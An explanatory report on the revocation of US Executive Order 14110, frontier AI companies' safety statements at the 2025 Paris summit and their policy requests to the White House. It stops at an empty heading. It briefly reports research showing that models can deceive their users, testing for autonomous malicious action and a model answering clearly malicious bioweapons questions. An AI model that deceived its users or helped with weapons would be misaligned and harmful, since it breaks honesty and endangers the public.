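# The revocation of US Executive Order 14110 and how frontier AI companies spoke about safety in 2025

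## What did Executive Order 14110 require of AI developers, and what did its revocation end?

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. It was the main federal policy on the safety of advanced AI until President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. Most of the order set tasks for federal agencies. A small part applied to frontier companies, firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They had to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests.

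Trump's Executive Order 14179 followed on 23 January 2025 and declared American dominance in AI the aim of policy. In February the AI Action Summit in Paris put opportunity ahead of safety, and in June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Observers disagreed from the first week about how the revocation would affect safety work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, expected companies to feel emboldened to pause safety measures, according to *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, an article by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. In the same article, Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution noted that much of Biden's order resembled the AI orders of Trump's first term. The industry had long argued that companies could adopt many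 governance principles voluntarily, and Venkatasubramanian called the new situation "a live experiment" in whether that was true.

### What companies had to report

An executive order binds the executive branch. It reaches private companies only where a statute gives the president some power over them, and Biden made little use of such powers in the order. The AGORA database of AI laws, in its entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, classifies the order as applying primarily to government. Axios reported in *What's next for the AI executive order* (2024) that the order largely did not aim to regulate the private sector and that the administration relied on voluntary commitments instead.

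The exception was section 4.2, which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). The term covered broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

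A company with such a model owed the government information on:

- its current and planned training activities, and the physical and cyber protections around them;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), and how they guarded them;
- the model's results in red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a system's flaws, and the measures the company took in response.

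The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write guidance on red-teaming. Until then, companies had to report any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software exploits, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to replicate itself. Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster also had to disclose its location and total computing power.

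Biden set interim thresholds in computing power, which the Commerce Department could later revise. A model fell under the duty if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. A computing cluster was covered if its machines were in one data centre, had fast enough connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that limit would take about eleven and a half days at full theoretical speed to reach the 10^26 threshold, but real training runs are well below that speed and take longer.

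Section 4.2 gave the government information about work that companies were already doing under their own rules. It did not require a company to obtain a licence or achieve a minimum test result, and it gave the government no power to delay a release. It also did not require any particular test, so a company that tested little had little to report. If tests revealed dangerous abilities, the company had only to describe them and say what it had done about them.

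The order's reporting requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president gather information about the industrial base. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security defended that choice when it proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The bureau argued that makers of aircraft, sensors and security software were building AI into products the military needed, so the government had to know which models existed, whether they were reliable, and whether an attacker could disable or steal them. It also had to prepare for adversaries who might use the models themselves. Some Republicans in Congress called this a flawed application of the law, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Section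 4.2 covered self-replication and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, which are far from questions of industrial capacity, and the bureau needed its argument about adversaries to connect them to the act. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Trump supporter, complained more broadly that onerous rules would hold America back while China pressed ahead.

### How far the duty was in force

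Accounts from January 2025 differ on whether the revocation ended a working requirement, but each is right about a different legal instrument. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote of a proposed rule with "theoretical requirements". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* described the duty to share details of powerful models as still in effect until the Monday of the revocation.

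The first was a mandatory survey, which the bureau sent on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the relevant kind of model. This needed no new rule because existing regulations on industrial surveys obliged companies to answer. The bureau later confirmed that it had collected information this way and mentioned companies that had completed the survey.

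The second was the rule that the bureau proposed on 11 September 2024, which would have replaced one-time reporting with quarterly reporting. Companies would have had to notify the bureau of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and then answer detailed questions within 30 days. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. The burden would have been small by regulatory standards. The bureau estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, and put the number of companies over the thresholds at between zero and 15.

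The Biden administration left office without issuing a final version of the proposed rule. As of 20 July 2026, eCFR's *Title 15*, the online edition of the federal rules on commerce, does not include the proposed section 702.7. The part on industrial surveys ends at section 702.6.

Almost nothing is known about what companies filed. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence, and the Inquirer noted that little had come out about how the exchanges worked in practice. The bureau acknowledged in September 2024 that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". A company could still have had something to report, because the duty also covered planned models, but the reports may have contained more about intentions and security arrangements than about the test results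 of released products. Nobody outside the government and the companies can show whether the reports changed how any model was trained or released.

### The commitments and agreements that stood apart from the order

Two other arrangements did more of the visible work, and neither drew its force from Executive Order 14110.

The White House voluntary commitments came first. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, accepted them in July 2023, three months before the order existed, and later signatories brought the total to sixteen. There were eight pledges:

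- to test models internally and externally before release;
- to share information about risks with governments and across the industry;
- to protect unreleased model weights;
- to let outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
- to develop ways, such as watermarking, of telling users that content is AI-generated;
- to report publicly on models' capabilities and limits;
- to give priority to research on risks to society;
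- to build AI that helps with major social problems.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering substantially the same ground came into force. No such federal regulation did, so by their own terms the commitments did not lapse in January 2025. No agency could enforce them as such before or after the revocation. Several overlap with section 4.2 of the order, especially on testing and the security of model weights, where the order had added a legal requirement to what the companies had already promised.

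The US AI Safety Institute, a body inside NIST, is harder to separate from the order because the administration announced it within days of the signing. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the order prompted the institute's creation, while Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, wrote only that it came "in the wake of" the order. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Commerce Department set up the institute under its own longstanding authority, and the institute then helped carry out work that the order had given to NIST. Section 4.1 fits this account, since it assigns guidelines on testing to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, and mentions no institute.

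In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release, for research and testing. By the end of the year it and its British counterpart had published joint evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The agreements were voluntary, and the revocation did not cancel them. The institute itself was more vulnerable because Congress had never written it into law, although a coalition of more than 45 companies, universities and other groups had urged it to. A new Commerce Secretary could therefore reshape the institute without congressional approval.

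### What ended, what went under review and what stayed

Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded 78 Biden-era actions. Its text (Federal Register, 2025) criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation, but gives no specific reason for revoking the AI order. The White House gave its reasons three days later, in a fact sheet on Executive Order 14179. *Trump administration signals support for domestic AI development*, a briefing by the law firm Davis Polk, quotes the fact sheet's objection to "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies developing and deploying AI".

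The revocation on 20 January 2025 immediately ended the instruction to collect reports on large models, their test results and large computing clusters, according to Davis Polk, IAPP and Bloomberg Government. It also removed the basis for the proposed quarterly reporting rule, which would have been stopped anyway by the freeze on new regulations that Trump ordered the same day. A companion proposal from January 2024, which would have made US cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models, also stalled.

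The revocation left the underlying legal powers in place. The Commerce Department's authority to survey industry comes from the Defense Production Act and an older executive order on delegation, and the survey regulations remained in effect. The cloud proposal had rested partly on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that this emergency was still in effect, in a letter printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The Trump administration or a later one could have asked the companies similar questions again without new legislation.

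By January 2025, the agencies had finished most of their assignments. According to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), Biden officials reported at the end of 2024 that agencies had met their goals except for a few deadlines that fell in 2025. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told the Inquirer, "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded." Revocation could not undo work already published, such as a NIST guide on generative AI and a report on cybersecurity.

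Trump dealt with what agencies had already done under the old order through Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Section 5 required three White House advisers to review those actions and identify any that might obstruct the new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as appropriate. The order named only two documents that had to be addressed, both Office of Management and Budget memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Neither memorandum had governed how frontier companies tested their models, and the office replaced both in April 2025.

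The National Security Memorandum on AI (NSM-25), which Biden issued on 24 October 2024, outlasted the revoked order. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the order had required the memorandum. But the memorandum was a separate presidential document, and Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, observed that Trump could rescind it on his first day. He did not do so, and Executive Order 14148 instead told the National Security Advisor to review all of Biden's security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

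NSM-25 mattered to frontier companies because it contained the fullest statement of the AI Safety Institute's purpose. The memorandum made the institute the government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary testing before and after release (White House, 2024). It gave the institute 180 days, to late April 2025, to pursue tests of at least two frontier models for their ability to assist cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, or act maliciously on their own. All of this was "subject to private sector cooperation". Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026 with *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). A Biden directive for voluntary pre-release testing therefore formally remained in place for more than sixteen months after the revocation, though this does not establish that officials followed it.

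The revocation left in place the voluntary commitments, the institute and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies also kept their frontier safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which each company publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards follow. Federal law on discrimination, employment and consumer protection still applied to AI, as Davis Polk reminded its clients, and state legislatures could still pass more laws. Two executive orders from Biden's last weeks, on data centres and on cybersecurity, also initially stayed in force, though Trump revoked the data-centre order in July 2025.

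### Safety function and framing

The immediate legal loss was therefore narrow: the government lost its right to receive information from AI developers. The larger risk was indirect. A company that tests its models partly because officials expect it to may test less once they stop asking, even if no rule ever required the tests.

Safety function means the tests, capability thresholds, safeguards, disclosures, staff and agreements with evaluators that an outsider can observe, regardless of how anyone describes them. Evidence that it had weakened would include a model released without the tests its predecessor had, a threshold raised in or dropped from a frontier safety policy, a closed safety team, or a late or missing system card (the document that reports a model's capabilities, tests and known risks). A new agreement that lets an outside group examine models before release would be evidence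 that it had strengthened.

Framing is the words and reasons an organisation uses to present its work. Evidence of a change would be a new name for the same team, "security" or "innovation" where earlier documents had "safety", or a letter in which a company defends testing to the government as a way to beat China, when it used to defend it as a way to prevent harm. A company can change its framing while running the same tests, or keep talking about safety while testing less, which is harder to spot. Some documents contain both framing and function. In a rewritten frontier safety policy, a new preamble is framing, while a new threshold is function because it changes what the company has committed to do.

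The two national security memoranda differ more in how they frame research than in the research they assign. Biden's memorandum told agencies to prioritise research on "AI safety and trustworthiness", security, robustness and reliability. Trump's replacement prioritises reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Much of the technical work could be the same under either description, but the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the old memorandum "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". The testing assignments themselves changed. The new memorandum requires tests of the systems that defence and intelligence agencies use, and its public text gives the Commerce Department no role in examining commercial models before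 release. Only a record of testing can show whether such examinations stopped.

### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2025

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110. The administration announces the US AI Safety Institute within days.
- **26 January 2024:** The Commerce Department sends its mandatory survey to developers of large models.
- **August 2024:** The institute signs testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
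- **11 September 2024:** The Commerce Department proposes quarterly reporting. It never issues a final rule.
- **24 October 2024:** Biden issues the National Security Memorandum on AI.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **23 January 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which orders a review of work done under the old order and calls for an AI Action Plan.
- **February 2025:** Governments and companies meet at the Paris AI Action Summit.
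- **3 June 2025:** The Commerce Department renames the institute CAISI.
- **23 July 2025:** The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs an order against state AI laws. The text from the White House (2025) tells the Federal Communications Commission's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, one that would preempt (that is, displace) conflicting state laws.

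## What did companies say after the revocation and at the Paris summit?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was one of the few frontier-company leaders to comment directly on the end of Executive Order 14110. In Davos on 22 January 2025, he told Bloomberg that the order was a simple thing that "didn't do much". He thought it had been a good thing, "but also not a big deal that it's being taken away" (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says OpenAI's 'Stargate' Venture Seems 'Chaotic'*, 2025). A day later, the White House called the order so burdensome that it would stifle innovation (O'Brien and Parvini, *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, 2025). The Commerce Department's low estimate of the paperwork is closer to Amodei's view.

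### The week of the revocation

Other executives in Davos talked about the new president but not the order. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said the administration was clearly going to encourage technology and was taking advice from people who understood the cutting edge. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, praised its "real willingness to lean in", and Ruth Porat, president of Google's parent company Alphabet, said Trump's team wanted to remove obstacles to building data centres. All three spoke to Bloomberg, whose report ran in The Edge Malaysia (2025). DW's *WEF* (2025) counted Hassabis and Friar among the executives who welcomed Trump's approach. Their remarks support that description, but neither was quoted on the revocation itself.

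Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia declined to comment on the revocation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump cuts Biden AI order in sign of lighter regulatory touch*. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, did comment. He said the order was too long but would not name a harmful part of it, and said there were parts "we strongly agree with", according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

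On 21 January, the day after revoking the order, Trump presented Stargate alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Stargate was a venture of OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the investment firm MGX. It planned to spend $500 billion over four years on computing infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, including $100 billion immediately. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) listed Microsoft and Nvidia as technology partners and promised American leadership in AI, hundreds of thousands of jobs, and a "strategic capability" to protect the country and its allies. It did not mention safety or the revoked order.

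Rivals questioned Stargate's funding. Elon Musk, who owns xAI and was then advising Trump, wrote that the backers did not have the money, and Altman replied that Musk was wrong. Amodei called the project "a bit chaotic", but he supported the administration's plans for more energy and faster permits and hoped it would keep Biden's limits on selling advanced chips to China.

In their reported remarks, none of these executives objected to the revocation or said whether their company would keep sharing test results with the government now that the order no longer required it. OpenAI and Anthropic could still do so voluntarily under their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

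### From Bletchley and Seoul to Paris

Three weeks later, many of the same people met in Paris. Britain had hosted the first summit in the series, called the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024. France named its summit, held on 10–11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, "action" meant the adoption of AI.

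France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries to the Paris summit, whereas Britain had capped attendance at its summit at 100 people from 30 countries with relatively advanced AI. The larger guest list made agreement harder but suited a government looking for investors. President Emmanuel Macron announced commitments of more than €109 billion for AI in France and offered the country's nuclear electricity to data-centre builders with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". The agenda was also broader, with innovation, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries as its official themes. Researchers discussed loss of human control over advanced AI, but mostly at side events.

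In the Paris summit's final declaration, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories call for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy" and praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety. CSIS nevertheless wrote that the concept of safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. The declaration doesn't mention any specific severe danger, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or systems that escape control. The only risk that the signatories promise by name to keep addressing is the risk to "information integrity". They merely "note" the pledges that companies made at the earlier summits and ask the companies for nothing new.

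On 11 February, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to discuss AI opportunity and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", according to the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. He said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" and argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He singled out two European laws, saying that the Digital Services Act pushed US companies into censorship and that the General Data Protection Regulation was too costly for small firms.

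Vance also gave governments a reason to distrust companies that asked for safety rules. Large incumbents can afford to comply and new competitors often cannot, so he suggested asking whether such a rule would help the public or the incumbent. The blogger thezvi rejected the premise that large companies were asking for these rules. He wrote in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had all fought the relevant regulations, in public and even harder in private, and that Anthropic's support had been lukewarm at best. Vance's test is reasonable for any particular rule, but it is less relevant to the revoked order's reporting duty, which applied only above very high computing thresholds and would have spared almost every new competitor.

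About sixty countries and regional bodies, including China, signed the declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The US delegation reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Tom Wells, a spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer, said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*. Wells insisted that the decision was "not about the U.S." But three Oxford academics writing in *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, thought that Britain was aligning itself with Washington and that it also preferred lighter regulation than the EU's.

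### What Anthropic said in Paris

Anthropic issued a statement in Amodei's name that thanked the French hosts but called the summit a "missed opportunity". Amodei expected AI systems that would amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, and he thought governments were not preparing for them. He listed three subjects that he thought should lead the next summit's agenda.

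The first was that democracies must stay ahead in AI, so that authoritarian states could not use it for military dominance. This required more attention to the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, and the "judicious use" of AI to defend free societies.

Amodei's second concern was security, specifically the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and the danger of powerful systems acting on their own. He cited a scientific report that nearly 100 experts had published before the summit, and Anthropic research showing that models can deceive their users unless developers train them very carefully. He welcomed the companies' voluntary safety plans but said governments "need to enforce the transparency of these plans". He also wanted governments to help measure the most serious risks, with outside evaluators taking part.

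The third subject was work. Anthropic had just released an index of the tasks people used its models for. Amodei asked governments to use their much larger resources to track AI's effect on jobs, and eventually to make sure everyone shared in the gains.

Amodei had already argued for beating authoritarian rivals in Davos three weeks earlier, when he defended the chip controls and said he was "very worried about 1984 scenarios". The order of topics in the statement was therefore not necessarily an adjustment to the new administration, even though Vance could accept that argument. The statement does not show how much of the emphasis was conviction and how much was tactics. Its request for enforcement was hardly tactical, because a leading company was asking for a safety rule in the same week that Vance told governments to be suspicious of such requests.

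### What OpenAI, Google and the others said

OpenAI (2025) published its statement on 7 February, before the summit opened. The statement began with economic growth, French customers and ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, then reported on the company's safety pledges. OpenAI said it had issued system cards for five models since Seoul, and that the US and British safety institutes had tested its o1-preview and o1 models. It said it would publish a new version of its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, later in the year and would continue fulfilling the Bletchley and Seoul commitments.

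The word "safety" appears eight times in OpenAI's statement and once in Anthropic's, which usually uses "security" instead. These counts are a misleading measure of which statement was stronger on safety, because Anthropic asked governments to make companies disclose their safety plans, while OpenAI described its own work and asked for no such rule.

Before the summit, Altman wrote in *Le Monde* that Europe had to "allow innovators to innovate" if it wanted growth (Machine.news, *Academics and industry leaders Paris AI summit wishlists*, 2025). In Paris he dismissed the need for further restrictions in Europe. He said that Vance had made many points he "really liked", especially about the size of the economic opportunity (Fox News, 2025). He also noticed the change from the earlier meetings, telling Axios that people were excited and that their attitude was "maybe we can figure out how to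 make this technology safe" (*"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025). OpenAI executives told Axios that in private meetings government leaders had been keener to talk about building data centres than about safety.

In *The AI Action Summit*, a speech given on 10 February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the biggest risk could be missing out" (Pichai, 2025). He mentioned problems such as inaccurate answers, deepfakes, the future of work, energy use and unequal access, but not weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. He wanted government policy to address risks without holding back innovation, rely on existing laws where it could, and be consistent across countries. He also said that Google would invest about $75 billion in 2025.

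Hassabis, who was in the audience, sounded closer to Amodei. In an interview with Axios (2025), he said that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep it safe. He said rules would work only if most countries agreed to them, and he thought countries were cooperating less. He also worried about how to stop "bad actors" from using openly released models to do harm. Hassabis and Pichai ran parts of the same company and spoke in the same week, so Pichai's speech is not good evidence that Google had stopped worrying about severe risks. It does show which message Google chose to give to heads of government.

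Microsoft and Meta both published a frontier safety policy by the time of the Paris summit, as they had promised in Seoul. CSIS observed that none of the companies that had kept this promise presented its policy at the event. They talked about innovation and new products instead.

### Why safety policies appeared at a summit that had turned away from safety

The explanation is a deadline set the previous year. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as companies from China, the Middle East and elsewhere. Each agreed to publish a policy on severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". More organisations joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows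 an addition to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), says what such a policy must contain. A company has to:

- assess the risks of its models before release and, as appropriate, during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable;
- explain how its safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds;
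- decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches them, up to not developing or deploying the model at all.

It must also tell the public how it carries all this out, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. It should give more detailed information to trusted parties such as its home government.

The signatories also reaffirmed a list of good practices that matches the eight White House voluntary commitments point by point, including red-teaming, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. The American companies had therefore made the same promises a second time, to two foreign governments, before Trump returned to office. He could revoke Biden's order but could not cancel these promises, which no government could enforce.

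Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed after the Bletchley summit. Google updated its policy around the time of the Paris summit, when Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also published theirs and xAI published a draft. By then, every major Western developer had a policy, according to thezvi, who judged them very uneven in quality.

These publications are the best evidence from early 2025 that the revocation did not make companies drop their safety commitments at once. With the order gone and Vance on his way to Paris, a company that wanted to abandon the Seoul promise had an ideal time to do it. But the evidence is limited, because the companies had had nine months to prepare and missing a public deadline would have been embarrassing. Publishing a document is also the easiest part of the commitment. In a call for papers that it still hosts, Britain's AI Security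 Institute had praised the promise to write such policies but added that it was "only the first step". The later steps had no deadline, and the governments in Paris did not set one.

### The UK institute changes its name

On 14 February, three days after the summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK institute was the closest counterpart to the US institute and had tested models with it.

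Kyle presented the change as a better label for existing work. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee that the new name reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Most of the severe misuse that frontier companies test for falls under that description.

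The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* did announce some changes, including a new criminal misuse team to be run with the Home Office and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to support economic growth. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, saw the changes as a turn towards defence and warned that using frontier models for national security carried serious risks. In the same weeks, however, Kyle was saying that Britain would legislate to make companies hand over models for the institute to test, according to a journalist quoted by thezvi, which would have been a stronger power than the institute had under its old name. CSIS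 noted widespread rumours in Paris that the US institute would soon drop "safety" from its name too.

### A correction or an abandonment

Supporters of the new direction thought the earlier summits had got the balance wrong. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, called them pessimistic and foreboding, and said interest groups had used them to try to slow or even pause AI development. It thought Vance had offered Europe a way back into the technology race, and that burdens on American companies would only leave room for authoritarian governments. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" and cited the British renaming as a sign that other countries agreed. He wanted governments to rely mainly on existing law and warned that Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia were considering European-style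 rules.

This is an argument against binding regulation, and Bletchley and Seoul had produced very little of it. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments included several that R Street and the Chamber wanted to protect. A government could accept every point about European law and still ask those companies in Paris how they had kept their promises.

Critics thought the summit did the most damage through what it failed to ask for. Yoshua Bengio, the AI pioneer who had coordinated the scientific report that Amodei cited, said the science called for leaders to take the risks much more seriously and the summit had missed the opportunity to do so. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, had hoped for progress towards binding commitments after Bletchley and felt that governments had "slammed the brakes". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged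 countries not to sign the declaration. Some of these critics were therefore pleased when the United States and Britain refused to sign, although the American reasons had little in common with theirs.

The critics overstated parts of their case. Thezvi condemned a leaked version of the declaration for ignoring earlier commitments, but the final text does mention them, if weakly. Outside industry, Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and work, but they too thought the summit had failed, because the leading democracies could not agree on a common approach to regulation.

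The critic thezvi argued that voluntary commitments can work if there are only a few companies, they are willing to cooperate, outsiders can see what they are doing, and governments can step in when something goes wrong. He thought revoking Biden's order had removed basic transparency, and with it the means of checking whether the companies kept their word. In the companies' Paris statements, only Anthropic asked governments to put something in its place.

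## What did companies ask Washington for in 2025, and how had their requests changed since 2023?

Executive Order 14179 gave the White House 180 days to produce an AI Action Plan. On 6 February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what the plan should include. OSTP's *Request for Information* (2025) was open to companies, universities, state and tribal governments and anyone else who replied by 15 March. OSTP wanted actions that would sustain American dominance in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" off private companies. NITRD, the federal office that collected the replies, has 10,068 of them on its web page, *Comments Received in Response to*.

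This was the frontier companies' first formal chance since the revocation to say what they wanted in place of Executive Order 14110. Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote on 13 March, and Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) has the same date. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that develops shared practices for managing severe risks, followed a day later with its *FMF Response* (2025). The Forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

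| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Voluntary, with rewards for taking part | More government capacity now; a duty on developers if evidence shows critical risks | Voluntary, led by the Commerce Department and NIST | Voluntary, before and after release |
| AI Safety Institute | "Reimagine" it as a single point of contact | Preserve it and build on its agreements | No mention | No mention |
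| Disclosure | Protect what companies share with the government | Encourage a common standard | Promote model cards; oppose broad mandates | No request |
| Liability | Protect companies that take part | No request | Do not hold developers responsible for customers' misuse | No request |
| State law | Preempt state rules on frontier models | No request | Preempt state rules on frontier models | No request |
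| Main reasons | China, freedom, growth | National security, China, shared prosperity | Innovation, competition, national security | National security, public safety |

None of the four asked the government to bring back the reporting duty that Trump had revoked less than two months earlier.

### Testing and the institute

All four wanted federal experts to keep examining frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Google and the Forum both reasoned that the government has expertise on such weapons that companies lack. The four disagreed about whether a company should be able to refuse these examinations.

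Only Anthropic was prepared to consider compulsory measures. It wrote that "if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks", the government should require developers like itself to test for them. To help officials produce and weigh that evidence, Anthropic asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, give evaluators access to classified computing facilities, and have NIST write a testing protocol with the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. It also recommended using Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, then under review, to speed up federal purchasing.

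Anthropic supplied some evidence itself, reporting that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. It said that voluntary exercises with the US and British institutes had validated its findings. Anthropic had also tested R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download. Anthropic believed that R1 did not have dangerous capabilities of its own, but found that it answered most questions about biological weapons even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious.

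Anthropic did not say how much evidence would be enough, who would judge it, or what should happen to a model that failed testing. Making the requirement conditional on evidence let the company support mandatory testing in principle without immediately asking a deregulating administration for a rule.

Lehane proposed that companies work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would run a single "front door" for them, perhaps through a reimagined institute. The department gave CAISI a similar remit in June. Companies could test models on secure federal premises and receive classified intelligence about threats, while officials would learn about new capabilities and compare American models with foreign ones. Participating companies would get an easier path to government contracts, protection for the information they shared, and relief from some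 state laws.

*American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) pointed out that most of the leading companies, including OpenAI, had already voluntarily committed to such testing under Biden. OpenAI's seven-month-old testing agreement with the institute had not exempted it from any state law, so Lehane was offering roughly the same access and asking for more in return.

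Google wanted NIST and the Commerce Department to create voluntary evaluations, write guidelines for "responsible scaling" and help build a private testing industry. It also proposed an international norm of "home government" testing, in which a developer would work with its own government on a narrow set of security tests and other countries would accept the results without repeating them. Testing would stay voluntary, but an American company that refused would lose a convenient route into foreign markets. The scheme would also make American evaluators more important and give bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute less reason to test American models. The Forum, of which Google is a member, asked the US government to work more closely with that institute.

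Support for the US institute extended beyond the AI companies. According to Just Security's comparison of submissions, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted to keep the institute but refocus it. The Center argued that without federal standards, states would respond to AI risks with conflicting rules. A company that disliked regulation could therefore support a federal testing body as a way to avoid those state rules.

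### State law, liability and disclosure

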